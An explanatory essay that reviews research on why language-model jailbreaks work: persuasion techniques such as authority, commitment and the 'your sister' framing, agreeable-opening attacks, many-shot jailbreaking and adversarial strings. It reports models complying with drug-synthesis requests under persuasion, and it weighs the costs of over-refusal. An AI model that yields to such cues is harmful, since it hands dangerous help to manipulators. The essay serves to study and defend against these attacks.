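# Jailbreaks and Pretraining on Human Conversation: Where the Vulnerability Comes From and What Removing It Costs

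## The argument and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next and adding a token. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making illegal drugs. Users have been finding inputs that get around these refusals, called jailbreaks, for about as long as the chatbots have existed.

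Many jailbreaks use persuasion that also works on people, with no technical trick. The user cites an expert, holds the model to something it has already agreed to, or appeals to family. One explanation is that models learn the habits that make them respond to such persuasion from human writing, that safety training leaves those habits in place, and that training them out would make the model a poor assistant. If that is right, developers can make jailbreaks rarer, but eliminating them would damage the model more than most developers would accept.

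### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. The first and larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast corpus. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this task as working out what follows the opening stretch of a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over the corpus, which penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the way its beginning suggests.

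That makes a base model odd to talk to. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gave the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model, produced more requests of the same sort, for explanations of gravity, relativity and the big bang. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, replied that people went to the moon and took pictures of what they saw. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." On a random webpage, the moon landing request could easily be one item in a list of exercises.

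Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining and turns the base model into an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. For InstructGPT, paid labelers wrote model answers and ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and OpenAI described it as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had. Developers have since put far more into post-training, but the idea that it is a thin layer over pretraining still shapes how people think about jailbreaks.

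### Counting jailbreaks

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak produces the forbidden behaviour. This rate depends a good deal on who or what judges each attempt. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases but did not grade accuracy, so an on-topic answer that was entirely wrong would have counted as a successful attack. A judge who required a usable answer would report a lower rate from the same transcripts.

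The opposite error is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer should get an answer. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. A safety-helpfulness trade-off occurs when making a model refuse more harmful requests also reduces its useful output.

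### What "conversational" text includes

The explanation concerns human conversation, which here means any text in which one person responds to another, or a writer imagines them doing so. This includes published letters and the chat logs that people post online. General pretraining corpora are much broader than chat logs. They draw on many domains, and webpages are the most common type of data, according to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). A good share of the web is conversational in this sense. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts webpages by format, has categories for comment sections, discussion forums, lists of frequently asked questions and creative writing, and it files newspaper interviews under audio transcripts. *Common Corpus* (2025), an openly licensed collection, includes StackExchange's question-and-answer forums and the transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube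 videos.

Fiction belongs on that list because it also depicts how people respond to each other. Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job, is torn between friendship and ambition, and finally writes her a lukewarm reference. The passage contains no conversation, but to write it plausibly the model needs some representation of what David wants and of how people treat friends who are also rivals. A developer who deleted every chat log from the corpus would still be training on novels, in which people often defer to doctors and keep promises they regret.

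### The argument in four steps

The clearest statement of the explanation comes from Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, an experiment in which classic persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. They are open about its standing: they "don't know exactly why" persuasion works on models, and offer this as the most plausible account. Put in full, and with a last step that goes further than they do, the argument runs:

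1. Pretraining teaches a model social patterns.
2. Safety training makes some of these patterns less likely to show, without erasing them.
3. A jailbreak supplies the cue that brings a pattern out.
4. The same patterns produce helpful answers, so removing them has a cost.

A social pattern is a regularity in human exchanges that a model can learn from text. Meincke and colleagues list deference to credentialed experts, the return of favours, consistency with earlier commitments and leniency toward one's own group. Models almost certainly absorb such regularities, since predicting human text well requires it, but it is contested whether a finished assistant's susceptibility comes from pretraining. Testing the assistant alone cannot settle this, because it has been through both pretraining and post-training. If an appeal to authority already shifts the output of a base model, which has had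 no post-training, that would support a pretraining origin. A shift that appears only after post-training would count against it. A better test would be to train several models from scratch on different data recipes (corpora that differ in their sources, filtering or mixing) and see whether susceptibility varies with the text.

There is suggestive evidence both for and against the second step. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, a one-line request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a chat. Instead of writing a poem, the model treated the line as part of a programming notebook file and filled in the rest, much as a base model would. The old behaviour seems to remain and to reappear when the setting changes. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first lines of a document of instructions for making a biological weapon, also without chat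 formatting, it changed the subject every time. In that case, safety training had affected behaviour well beyond the conversations it used. They say it is "very poorly understood" how much post-training adds to a model and how much it only draws out what is already there. They cite one result in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seem to have learned chess skills from scratch during fine-tuning.

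Safety training only suppressed the old behaviour if a little further training, or a small intervention on the model's internal activity, brings it back. If the model has to be taught the behaviour again from scratch, safety training erased it, and this step of the argument fails.

To show that a jailbreak works by cueing a social pattern, an experimenter needs matched prompts with the same request, length and tone, and the social cue in only one of them. If the model complies more often when the cue is present, that supports the third step. But some jailbreaks have no social content, which counts against the step as a general account. Researchers have optimised against a model's internals to find near-gibberish strings that make it comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues concede that these strings are in tension with their own view of an assistant as a human-like character, since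 no character would become more obliging on hearing nonsense. They reply that the strings exploit a bug in the underlying model, roughly as if someone had got a story's author drunk. They may be right, but then the argument about social patterns explains only some jailbreaks.

The fourth step is the one with practical consequences, and its best support comes from particular examples. A nurse who mentions her job should get a fuller answer about dosages than a child would, which is deference to expertise. A user who sets out the rules of a task in one message should be able to rely on them ten messages later, which is consistency with commitments. Meincke and colleagues suggest that people may get better work out of a model by treating it as a good manager treats a colleague, but they do not claim that removing the susceptibility would destroy the usefulness. If that further claim is true,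 training against jailbreaks will increase over-refusal or make models ignore legitimate context, whatever method the developer uses.

A single method that cut jailbreaks without such a loss would refute the fourth step. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a candidate. It treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same and only the surface of the prompt changes. The method uses the model's own refusal of the plain request to train its response to the disguised one. The training set held only 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a jailbroken version. The title describes the loss of capability as minimal, but such a result bears on the fourth step only for the abilities tested, and a mathematics test would not detect a loss of tact.

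At least one earlier training cost proved easy to avoid. In 2022, OpenAI found that training on customers' tasks made its models worse at some academic language tests, a loss it called an "alignment tax". Mixing a small fraction of the original pretraining data back in largely fixed this. *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (simeon_c, 2026), an opinion piece, raises a different worry. It argues that guardrails strong enough to hold against every manipulation make models paranoid about anything near the forbidden subject. On this account, the harm comes from the safety training itself and doesn't require the loss of any social pattern. The piece also says that current models resist jailbreaks far better than any human could resist comparable pressure. If so, habits learned from people don't limit how firm a model can be.

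### The text or the objective

The argument is two arguments that are often made together. The first is that the fault lies in the text. People defer, reciprocate and give in, and they write about doing so, so a model trained on their writing will do the same. The second is that the fault lies in the next-token objective. A model trained to continue text will also continue an answer it should never have begun. Wei and colleagues use this second argument to explain why some jailbreaks try to get the reply to open agreeably. They argue that once a response is under way, the pretraining objective heavily favours continuing it over abruptly reversing.

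The two explanations call for different remedies. If the vulnerability comes from the text, a developer could filter or rewrite the corpus and expect a model that is harder to jailbreak. If it comes from the objective, training only on encyclopedia articles would not remove it, and the developer would have to change the training procedure or add safeguards outside the model. The objective explains the gibberish attacks better than the text does. Researchers found those strings by searching for whatever makes a reply open with agreement, and as Marks and colleagues note, a model that has begun by agreeing tends to keep complying.

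The two versions are hard to separate. The objective, −log p(next token | all the tokens before it), rewards predicting whatever usually comes next in the corpus, with no built-in preference for finishing what one has started. In human writing, an enthusiastic "Certainly" is rarely followed by a refusal. If people in the corpus often stopped mid-sentence and changed their minds, the same objective would teach a model to do that. So an experiment that changes the text can weaken the objective version too, provided it changes how often writers reverse course and doesn't merely remove rude or dangerous material. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Lennart Meincke said he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely "given the nature of the technology", a phrase that would fit either version.

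### Rival accounts

The vulnerability may come mostly from post-training rather than pretraining. Labelers reward answers that feel polite, helpful and cooperative, and a model that learns to please users this way will also comply with people it should refuse. Meincke and colleagues include post-training in their account as a second stage that reinforces what pretraining taught, but it could also produce the vulnerability alone. OpenAI described a form of this problem in 2022, when it warned that teaching models to follow instructions might make them easier to misuse. If so, the remedy is to change what labelers reward, and a base model should be much less vulnerable than the assistant made from it. Experiments that compare models before and after preference training can test this prediction.

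Another possibility is that safety training covers too few situations. The best-known version of this idea comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that safety training can fail in two ways. In the first, which they called competing objectives, an attacker writes a prompt that sets a model's training to predict text and follow instructions against its training to be safe. The request for an agreeable opening is an example. When the researchers replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers. The second, which they called mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in an unusual encoding but fail to refuse it.

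Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on both ideas, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then the leading models. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 adapted from the developers' own safety testing. Those models are long gone, and the distinction between the two ideas is now more useful than the results, which reveal little about today's models. Competing objectives closely resembles the next-token version of the argument. Only mismatched generalization is a true rival, because it doesn't depend on any social pattern. It also suggests an obvious fix, which is to make safety training as broad as the model's abilities. Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would achieve this on its own.

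On a more pessimistic reading, jailbreaks are a sign that the model learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on an online forum, argues for this reading using plainly harmful requests. The model's training data is enough for it to classify these requests as harmful, no labeler ever rewarded an answer to them, and companies have strong incentives to stop the answers. Yet changing the language, tense or file format has been enough to get one. The post concludes that models learned narrow stand-ins for the rule against helping people do serious harm rather than the rule itself.

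Commenters on the post objected. One argued that some jailbreaks get the model to play a different character, so the well-behaved assistant's goals haven't changed, but it is no longer the character speaking. Other jailbreaks tell a story in which answering would be the decent thing to do, and a model that believes the story fails in judgement more than in values. The post's author replied that the system as a whole has to be safe, whichever character is speaking. That seems right as a standard for developers, but it doesn't help to explain why jailbreaks work. Goal misgeneralisation predicts failures on unfamiliar input, with or without a social cue, while the argument from human text predicts failures on input that resembles the ways people influence one another.

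Another possible explanation is that models are simply fragile. The post rejects this because models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. But one commenter pointed out that a carefully tuned jailbreak becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it. A paraphrase keeps the expert, the promise or the sister in the story, so if the social cue alone explained the jailbreak's effect, most of that effect should survive.

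## Experiments that try persuasion on finished models

The third step of the argument, that a jailbreak works by supplying a social cue, is the easiest to test on a finished model. Meincke and colleagues ran a large test of it in 2026, pairing each persuasive prompt with a neutral one of similar length, tone and context.

### Three models and 126,000 conversations

They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then among the smaller and cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With reasoning switched on, all three wrote out some deliberation before replying. Every conversation contained a request for instructions on synthesizing a regulated substance.

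The researchers avoided hand-picking the substances by starting from the US federal drug schedules and a government list of precursor chemicals. They grouped the candidates by pharmacological category and tried each one in a pilot. They kept those that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then drew one per category: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor. Three models, six substances, seven techniques and two versions of each prompt make 252 combinations, or 126,000 conversations at 500 per combination.

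The seven techniques come from the work of Robert Cialdini, a psychologist of persuasion who co-wrote the study. In the authority pair, Marie Curie and a stranger are both nearby, and either one asks the question. In the unity pair, the person asking is either a stranger or "your sister". For liking, the user praises the model's explanations. For reciprocity, the user offers the model notes on a related substance, either copied out by hand or photographed. For scarcity, the user mentions a system that is about to restart, and for social proof, that students often look for ways to do the synthesis. For commitment, the user first asks an easier, related question, which the model answers.

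Another language model graded the replies. Refusals counted as no compliance, replies that named reagents but withheld quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and replies that gave those specifics counted as full compliance. Two human raters checked a random sample, which Dolan (2026) puts at 70 conversations in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, a news report with interviews. The raters' grades correlated with the model's at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare averages over thousands of conversations, though a fair number of individual grades are probably wrong. Dolan describes the headline rates as covering compliance "in some capacity", so they include partial answers.

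Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% overall, but the increase varied a good deal by technique. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates in the columns before it.

| Technique | Neutral prompt | Persuasive prompt | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
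| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 |

Knowledge at Wharton wrote that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" of compliance. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the pooled data, they rose from 0.353/0.647, or 0.546, to 0.513/0.487, or 1.053, which is a factor of 1.93, just short of double. An analysis that allowed for the different starting rates of each model and substance might put the factor above two, since pooling groups with different starting rates tends to pull it toward one. The bigger risk is that readers will take "odds" to mean probability and think that compliance doubled, when it rose by 45%, from about 35 conversations in a hundred to 51.

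The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, since compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a technique, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The size of the effect depends heavily on the commitment technique, which accounts for about a third of it. Across the other six techniques, compliance rose from roughly 34% to 46%.

Knowledge at Wharton also picked out the most striking case. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked about the steroid and 66% of the time when "your sister" asked. The third step predicts this difference, since only the person making the request had changed. The 60-point jump is nearly three times the average for unity, so it shows how large the effect can get but is a poor guide to its usual size.

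### What the neutral prompts reveal

Compliance varied more among the neutral prompts than it did, on average, between neutral prompts and their persuasive partners. With the same models and substances, it ranged from 19% for the neutral liking prompt to 57% for the neutral social proof prompt, a spread of 38 points. The average persuasion effect was 16 points.

In the published example, the neutral prompt for commitment is just the question. It got compliance 47% of the time, more than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Averaged over the models and substances, someone who told the sister story would have done no better than someone who simply asked. Perhaps the scene, in which a stranger walks up to a chemistry student and asks about a controlled drug, makes refusal more likely, and mentioning the sister offsets most of that effect. The matched pairs still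 show that the social cue matters, but not that persuasion works better than a plain request.

The choice of substances also limits the result. The researchers kept requests that models already sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which was sensible because it left room for persuasion to show an effect. But developers worry most about requests that a model should refuse every time, and the 16-point rise may not apply to those.

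### An earlier and larger effect

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) had reported a much bigger effect on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it answers. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0% with persuasion. In half of the conversations, the user asked the model to call them a jerk, and in the other half, the user asked how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. The judge marked each response only as compliant or not.

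The effect shrank to 16 points in 2026, which Meincke and colleagues called unsurprising because the first study had used a smaller model without reasoning and an easier request, the insult. The insult can't account for much of the difference, since persuasion added 39 points for the insult and 38 for lidocaine in the first study. The model, the substances, the grading and the wording of the prompts all changed between the two studies, so it's impossible to tell how much of the drop came from reasoning.

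GPT-4o mini's compliance depended heavily on wording. When asked outright about lidocaine, it complied in 0.7% of conversations. It complied in 99.9% with the neutral liking prompt, which remarked that humans are impressive compared with other animals, asked for a favour and mentioned a chemistry question. That left almost no room for flattering the model instead of humans to increase compliance. For the insult request, the neutral social proof prompt told the model that only 8% of other language models had agreed to such a request, and it complied 90.4% of the time. Adding three more insults and two more drugs, in 70,000 further conversations, reduced the average effect of the persuasion techniques from 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment was consistently the most reliable technique, but the ranking of the others varied.

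The researchers also ran a pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, with 49 pairings of a request and a technique. They excluded 12 pairings in which the neutral prompt succeeded every time and 10 in which neither the neutral nor the persuasive prompt ever succeeded. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If the 22 excluded pairings count as no effect, the average rise over all 49 is under six percentage points.

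### Models that notice

Newer models sometimes recognize that the user is trying to persuade them. Meincke and colleagues found reasoning traces with remarks such as "The user is trying to butter me up". Two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, told Dolan that a model that detects a tactic will do the opposite of what the user wants, and that "compliance rates plummet". Time pressure had an effect only when they mentioned an upcoming restart in passing, among a lot of dull information.

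The researchers chose their prompts partly by finding out what worked on modern models, so the 16-point figure reflects some search for effective wording. An attacker would search too, probably harder. But the average user who flatters a chatbot or invents a deadline may well get less compliance than the neutral prompt would.

The researchers see the backlash as another human trait, because people also resist persuasion more once they notice it. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to refute. If both compliance and resistance count as copying people, the explanation needs to predict which one a given prompt will produce, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

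Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model becomes more likely to do something if the prompt cites a survey in which people said the model should do it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits the idea that the susceptibility comes from human text, which has many examples of people following other people and very few of AIs following AIs. If the model had instead inferred, independently of that text, that its peers' behaviour is informative, the survey of AIs should, if anything, have had more effect.

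They gave no figures for this comparison, though, and their earlier results complicate it. *Call Me A Jerk* tested social proof on GPT-4o mini by telling it that 92% of language models had complied with the request for an insult, or 8% in the neutral version. The model complied 95.8% of the time with the persuasive version and 90.4% with the neutral one, so a survey of AIs did have a small effect. Post-training could also explain the result, since it teaches models to serve people, and a model might learn from that alone to give more weight to what people want than to what other models do.

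### Where the researchers think it comes from

In the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues proposed a specific pattern in text to explain each technique. They suggested that titles and credentials come before words such as "should" and "must" in many passages, so a credential makes a compliant continuation more probable. They also suggested that praise often comes before a request for help, that a gift or favour often comes before a request that the other person grants, and that advertisements put "only 24 hours left" next to "act now". They wrote that such sequences "likely" occur often, but did not count them in any corpus.

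Their second proposed cause is human feedback in post-training, which rewards polite, cooperative answers. In 2025 Meincke and colleagues presented both causes as speculation, and in 2026 they called the combination the most plausible account. The new experiment made the effect more certain but added no evidence about its source. They stress that models from three companies were all susceptible, which rules out a quirk of one company's training. But all three companies use both pretraining and post-training, so either stage could be the source. Determining which one requires a comparison with base models.

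Meincke and colleagues also argue that because persuasion works with reasoning switched on, the susceptibility comes from patterns absorbed during training rather than from explicit reasoning. But they never tested with reasoning switched off, so they can't say whether reasoning reduced the effect, increased it or made no difference. Some of the reasoning traces also mention the tactic, which suggests that reasoning sometimes plays a part.

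Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, attribute the vulnerability mostly to post-training. In their account, a model learns during pretraining how people yield to authority and peer pressure. Post-training then rewards it for keeping a conversation coherent and responding to emotion, as a person would, and this strengthens the habits that make people easy to manipulate. They call the result "over-optimized social priors", where a prior is an expectation the model has before it receives a particular request. They argue that the model complies because the person it is imitating would have complied.

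They express this as an inequality. Given a persona, a manipulation strategy and a harmful request, the jailbreak succeeds when the probability of a compliant reply exceeds the probability of a refusal:

P(comply | persona, strategy, request) > P(refuse | persona, strategy, request)

This restates what a successful jailbreak is, and it would be equally true if the cause were gaps in safety training or plain fragility. To support it, they gave GPT-4 eleven personas and tried a range of manipulation strategies on each. Success depended on the combination of persona and strategy, and some personas were much easier to manipulate than others. This is good evidence that the character a model is playing affects its safety. It doesn't show that post-training over-optimized anything, because they never examined a model that hadn't yet been post-trained.

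Liu and Lin's account predicts that preference training makes a model more susceptible, as does the rival account that blames post-training alone. They also admit that in their experiments, as in most on commercial chatbots, an outside researcher can't always tell whether a harmful answer means that the model itself failed to refuse or that the attack got past a separate filter around it.

### Persuasion as an attack, and the price of blocking it

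Two years earlier, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) had automated persuasion attacks in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using any of them. They first sent 33,600 rewritten requests to an ordinary GPT-3.5, which had blocked all of the originals. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority worked best, succeeding in over 60% of attempts for some kinds of harm, while threats were comparatively ineffective.

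In their main experiment, they tested 50 harmful requests. Each trial ran through the 40 techniques, stopping at the first success, and each request got up to ten trials. A request counted as broken if any of as many as 400 attempts earned the highest score for harm. On this measure, they broke Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on at least 92% of the requests. Because it allows so many attempts, the figure isn't comparable with the rates that Meincke and colleagues measured in single conversations. A developer can use it to estimate how often a persistent attacker could succeed, but it shows very little about how much a given social cue changes a reply.

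Claude 1 and Claude 2 complied with none of the 50 requests in three trials. Anthropic had also pretrained them on large amounts of human writing, so human text alone evidently doesn't make a model easy to persuade. Zeng and colleagues suggested that the difference might come from Anthropic's use of AI feedback in place of some human feedback. But the Claude models of the time were vulnerable to elaborate role-play, and the sister story later worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the resistance of Claude 1 and Claude 2 may have been narrower than these results suggest.

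Zeng and colleagues connected the weakness to pretraining text. They noted that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a widely used web corpus, and that websites are full of designs meant to nudge people into buying things. The word count is weak evidence because it includes essays about persuasion and misses most successful sales pitches. They also warned that removing all persuasive text might make models less useful. That warning is an early version of the argument's fourth step, but they didn't test it.

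The researchers tested defences that don't change the model's training, and measured their effect on response quality with MT-bench, which scores replies to open-ended questions out of ten. Without any defence, GPT-4 scored 8.97 and complied with 92% of the requests. Telling it that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong cut compliance to 38% and lowered the score to 8.85. Adding a second model, trained to reduce each prompt to its core request, cut successful attacks to 2% but lowered the score to 6.65.

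Zeng and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the figures are more mixed. An untrained summarizer lowered the MT-bench score even more than the trained one did, to 6.51, and still let through 46% of the requests. Summarizing probably hurts because it removes detail from every prompt, including the harmless ones, and that loss has nothing to do with social patterns. The instruction, the defence aimed most directly at persuasion, lowered the score by only 0.12 points while preventing more than half of the successful attacks. MT-bench doesn't measure whether the model still gives a nurse a fuller answer than a child. To find out, researchers would have to test good persuasion alongside bad, as some later training methods do.

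The same instruction also cut the success rate of gibberish strings on GPT-3.5 from 86% to zero. Zeng and colleagues took this as a hint that all jailbreaks might be forms of persuasion, with the gibberish acting as a persuasive message that people can't read. A simpler reading is that telling a model to be cautious makes it refuse more often, whatever form the attack takes. Zeng and colleagues didn't report a test for over-refusal, which would have helped decide between these explanations. The rewritten prompts soon stopped working on updated versions of the models.

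### The same cues with nothing harmful at stake

Safety training makes persuasion hard to measure, because a refusal can have many causes. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only harmless requests. They gave models two contradictory instructions, for example to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces productivity. They put a phrase before the second instruction and recorded which instruction the model followed. The experiment used 50 pairs of instructions, each in both orders, and 400 phrases that covered 13 strategies and averaged eight words. All five models, from Moonshot, Qwen and Mistral, have open weights.

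Without any phrase, the models usually tried to satisfy both instructions and followed only the second in 3.8% of cases. With an eight-word persuasive phrase, they followed only the second in 46.9%. The researchers also tried meaningless filler in the same position, which produced 26.3%, so more than half of the shift came from having any text there. The remaining 20.6 points are a better estimate of the effect of the words' meaning. The neutral prompts in the drug experiment provide a similar control, because most of them are about as long as their persuasive counterparts. Zeng and colleagues had no such control, since they compared their rewritten requests only with the plain originals.

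The strategies ranked similarly across models, but the ranking was quite different from the one in the drug experiment. Reciprocity worked best for Geng and colleagues, followed by claims to be the model's administrator or superior and by blunt orders to ignore everything else. For Meincke and colleagues, it had tied for last. Social proof, which had the third-largest effect on the drug requests, averaged 26.1% here, no better than filler.

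Some of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. One of the social proof phrases that Geng and colleagues used was that most AI assistants could do the task, whereas the drug prompt referred to students. If a survey of AIs really doesn't sway newer models, a phrase about AI assistants shouldn't either. The reciprocity prompts also differed. Meincke and colleagues gave the model notes in both versions and varied only how much trouble the user had taken over them, while Geng and colleagues compared a reminder of the user's patience with no reminder. Geng and colleagues also found that small changes in phrasing made a large difference even within a single strategy. Their experiment supports Meincke and colleagues' warning against treating the earlier results as a ranking.

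The smallest model, Mistral 7B, responded least. Geng and colleagues suspect that it resisted because it was too weak to pick up the social cues. Zeng and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 gave way sooner than GPT-3.5. Yet the newest models in the drug experiment sometimes recognized the tactic and refused. These findings may be compatible if a model needs some understanding of a cue to respond to it and more to recognize it as a trick.

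It isn't obvious that the models did anything wrong when the requests were harmless. If a user gives two conflicting instructions and marks one as urgent, a good assistant would probably follow the urgent one. Geng and colleagues say this kind of susceptibility might be a bias to correct or a "faithful social calibration" absorbed from human text, depending on where the model is used. That supports one part of the fourth step, that the same sensitivity helps in one setting and harms in another. It remains an assumption that the models absorbed this sensitivity from human text, because all five had already been through instruction training.

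### Keeping a promise or continuing a pattern

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies by Meincke and colleagues, but it is also the technique whose effect is least clearly social. In the other pairs, the prompts differ in how they describe the person or the situation. In the commitment pair, the model first answers a similar question, and its answer stays in the conversation. A person might then feel bound to be consistent, but a model might just treat the earlier answer as an example of what comes next. Geng and colleagues used commitment phrases that only mentioned past help, with no earlier answer to copy, and these did worse than most of their other strategies.

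The clearest evidence on learning from examples comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). The researchers filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real question at the end. Five such exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic give the undesirable answers on a personality questionnaire.

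The effect grew in a regular way. Writing n for the number of examples, Anil and colleagues fitted

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how improbable the harmful reply is on average, so it falls as the attack gets stronger. C sets its starting height, α sets how fast it falls with more examples, and K is the level it would approach with unlimited examples. The same kind of curve, a power law, also described harmless tasks in which the model learned from examples how to answer trivia or logic questions. People rely on this ability, called in-context learning, whenever they show a model a few samples of what they want.

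They then followed the curve through safety training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised C and left α about the same, even when the training included examples of this very attack. If K is negligible, reaching a given level L takes

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

examples. Doubling C therefore multiplies the number an attacker needs by 2^(1/α), which would be four if α were 0.5. That is real protection when the model can read only short prompts, and much less when it can read several novels' worth. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, put it bluntly: fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

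This is stronger evidence for the second step of the argument than anything in the persuasion experiments. Safety training made the bad behaviour less likely at the start, but the model still picked it up from examples as quickly as before. However, the ability that survived is a general one to learn from a prompt, not a social pattern like deference or loyalty.

When Anil and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the user appeared to give the harmful answers and the assistant appeared to ask the questions, the examples took effect at the same rate. This makes a social explanation even less likely, because the swap should have mattered if the model was trying to stay consistent with its own earlier answers. The result isn't quite conclusive. Over many examples, the model's internal representation of unusual labels came to resemble that of the normal ones, so the model may have inferred which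 speaker was meant to be the assistant. Copying also doesn't obviously explain everything about commitment. One earlier answer raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the lidocaine request from 0.7% to 100%, while five had no effect on Claude 2.0, although Claude was asked much more harmful questions.

The many-shot study also makes the fourth step more concrete. Anil and colleagues argue that if the same mechanism inside a model handles both harmful and harmless examples, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning. Their only evidence for a shared mechanism was the similar shape of the curves. They also found that putting warnings before and after the prompt, which leaves the mechanism unchanged, cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Showing the model examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. They did not measure the warnings' drawbacks for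 ordinary users, leaving that to later work.

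## Mathematical arguments that the vulnerability persists and that removal has a price

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) set out a mathematical model of alignment in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. If it describes real language models, safety training that leaves any trace of a bad behaviour also leaves a prompt that will bring it back. A year later, the many-shot study found something similar, that safety training only delays the attack.

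### Why a small trace is enough

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The probability of any text s is

P(s) = w·P_bad(s) + (1 − w)·P_good(s)

where P_bad(s) and P_good(s) are the probabilities that each generator would write s, and w is the weight on the bad generator before anyone has typed a prompt. The generators could correspond to different sources of training text, some toxic and some polite. Safety training lowers w.

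A prompt shifts the weights, because it is evidence about which generator is at work. Bayes' rule gives

odds of the bad generator after s = w/(1 − w) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s)

Suppose the bad generator is twice as likely as the good one to write each sentence of the prompt, so that each sentence doubles the odds in favor of the bad generator. If w is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. After six sentences they are 64 to 99, a probability of 39%, and the seventh sentence raises the probability to 56%. If safety training had cut w to 0.01%, the odds would start at 1 to 9,999 and the attacker would need 14 sentences to pass 50%, only seven more for a bad generator that is a hundred times rarer.

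In general, the number of sentences grows with the logarithm of 1/w. Wolf and colleagues call the generators β-distinguishable if, on text from the bad generator, the logarithm of P_bad/P_good rises by more than β per sentence on average. Doubling corresponds to a β of about 0.69. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad generator's average score never exceeds some negative level γ. They then prove that a prompt of

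(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

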